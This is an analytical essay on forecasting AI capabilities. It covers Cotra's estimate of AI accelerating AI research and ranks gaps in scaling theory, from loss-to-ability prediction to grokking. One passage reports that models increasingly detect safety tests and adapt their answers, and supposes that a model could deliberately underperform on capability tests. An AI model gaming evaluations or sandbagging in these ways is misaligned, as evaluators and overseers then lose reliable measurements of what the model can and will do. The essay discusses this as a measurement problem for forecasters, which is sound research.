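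In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of AI research.

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
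2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows as the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes even more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Each step of the argument is rough, but it implies that progress could accelerate further as AI improves, which a straight line fitted to past scores could not show. Causal arguments can also predict a slowdown. If recent gains came largely from companies moving compute into reinforcement learning, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the compute budget.

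These arguments concern the inputs to training, such as labour, compute and model size. Neither depends on how a network represents features or why its loss follows a power law. The case for forecasting from causes is therefore strong, but so far it mostly supports tracking those inputs. For the next year or so, the best available method is probably to combine trends with information about the inputs. Understanding the mechanisms inside a model would help most with abilities that have no trend because nobody has yet built a test for them.

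Both approaches rely on tests, and models increasingly recognise them. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes work in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This is mainly a problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, since a model usually can't pass a hard exploit test without having the skill. But if a model deliberately did badly on a capability test, the trend would appear to flatten, and researchers examining its internals would be studying how it behaves under test.

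### Ranking the gaps

The table applies the three questions to each gap, starting with the most important.

| Gap | Does it concern frontier training? | Would closing it change a forecast? | Can measurement replace theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From loss to a particular ability | Yes | Yes, by showing which ability to expect and when | Not before the model exists |
| Abilities that need the right prompt or tools | Yes | Yes, by showing what a model can already do | Partly, because a failed search proves little |
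| Training after pretraining | Yes | Yes, by showing how strong the finished model will be | Mostly, for developers during the run |
| Chance in when abilities appear | Unknown | It would change the range of uncertainty | Only by repeating the run |
| Scaling exponents | Yes | Slightly | Yes, by training small models |
| Double descent and grokking | Rarely | Hardly | Yes |

**From loss to a particular ability.** Predicting a particular ability from a model's loss is the most important gap because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and extrapolating scores from smaller models has worked for only a minority of tasks. A theory that derived the loss at which an ability becomes possible would help predict which abilities to expect and when. Trends don't fill this gap, because a time horizon gives a date but doesn't identify a harmful ability, and Epoch AI could measure the jump in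 exploit development only because others had already built tests for it.

**Abilities that need the right prompt or tools.** A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have missed a prompt or set of tools that works. An attacker needs to find only one. Nobody can yet predict which tasks a model will learn from its prompt, so testers can't use theory to decide when to stop looking. The opposite problem arose in the biology trial, where ordinary users got less out of the models than benchmark scores suggested.

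This gap comes second because testers can narrow it with more attempts, better tools and fine-tuning on the task, whereas they can't test the abilities of a model that nobody has trained. There is still a good case for putting it first. Every forecast starts from an estimate of what current models can do, and if that estimate is too low, the test results won't show it.

**Training after pretraining.** Reinforcement learning has greatly raised capability scores while leaving pretraining loss unchanged, which is a reason to rank this gap higher. But developers can test the model throughout the run, stop if a dangerous ability appears, and fit a curve to the early results, although the curve's ceiling is uncertain. Regulators and outside researchers usually see only the finished model, so this gap may well matter most for them.

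**Chance in when abilities appear.** Small models trained from different random seeds can differ in whether they acquire an ability at all, but nobody knows whether this happens in frontier models. With a theory of this, forecasters would know how wide to make their ranges, though their central estimates would probably change less. Developers also find out which abilities their own model acquired when they test the finished model. The gap would matter more if people used one company's model to judge the safety of another's, because if chance has a large effect, the absence of a harmful ability in one model is weak evidence that a rival model of the same size will lack it too.

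Developers can measure scaling exponents by training small models, even without a theory that explains them. The best argument for ranking this gap higher is that a small error in predicted loss can become a large error in a predicted score. A theory might also show that the power law bends at some scale beyond any existing model, which would matter for forecasts many years ahead. For the next model, though, refitting the curve with current methods and data is likely to give a better estimate than any theory now available.

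Double descent rarely appears in language models, and developers know how to avoid it. Knowing the exact height of the peak in a deep network's test error would not help anyone predict a dangerous capability.

There is a stronger case for ranking grokking among the gaps that matter most. In the modular addition network, the general algorithm began to form long before test accuracy jumped. If a dangerous ability developed the same way, tests would miss it until it was nearly complete, and only someone looking inside the model would have any warning. Frontier training might also provide the conditions for grokking, since reinforcement learning can reuse a limited set of problems many times.

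Ability can indeed build up while scores stay flat, but this also happens without grokking, as when a network learns parity or learns where to attend without memorising anything first. The known warning signs of grokking are either unreliable or impossible to compute without knowing the finished algorithm. A reliable sign of hidden progress in a frontier model would be extremely valuable, and finding one is part of the problem of linking training to particular abilities. Explaining why small networks take so long to generalise after memorising would help with that problem only indirectly.
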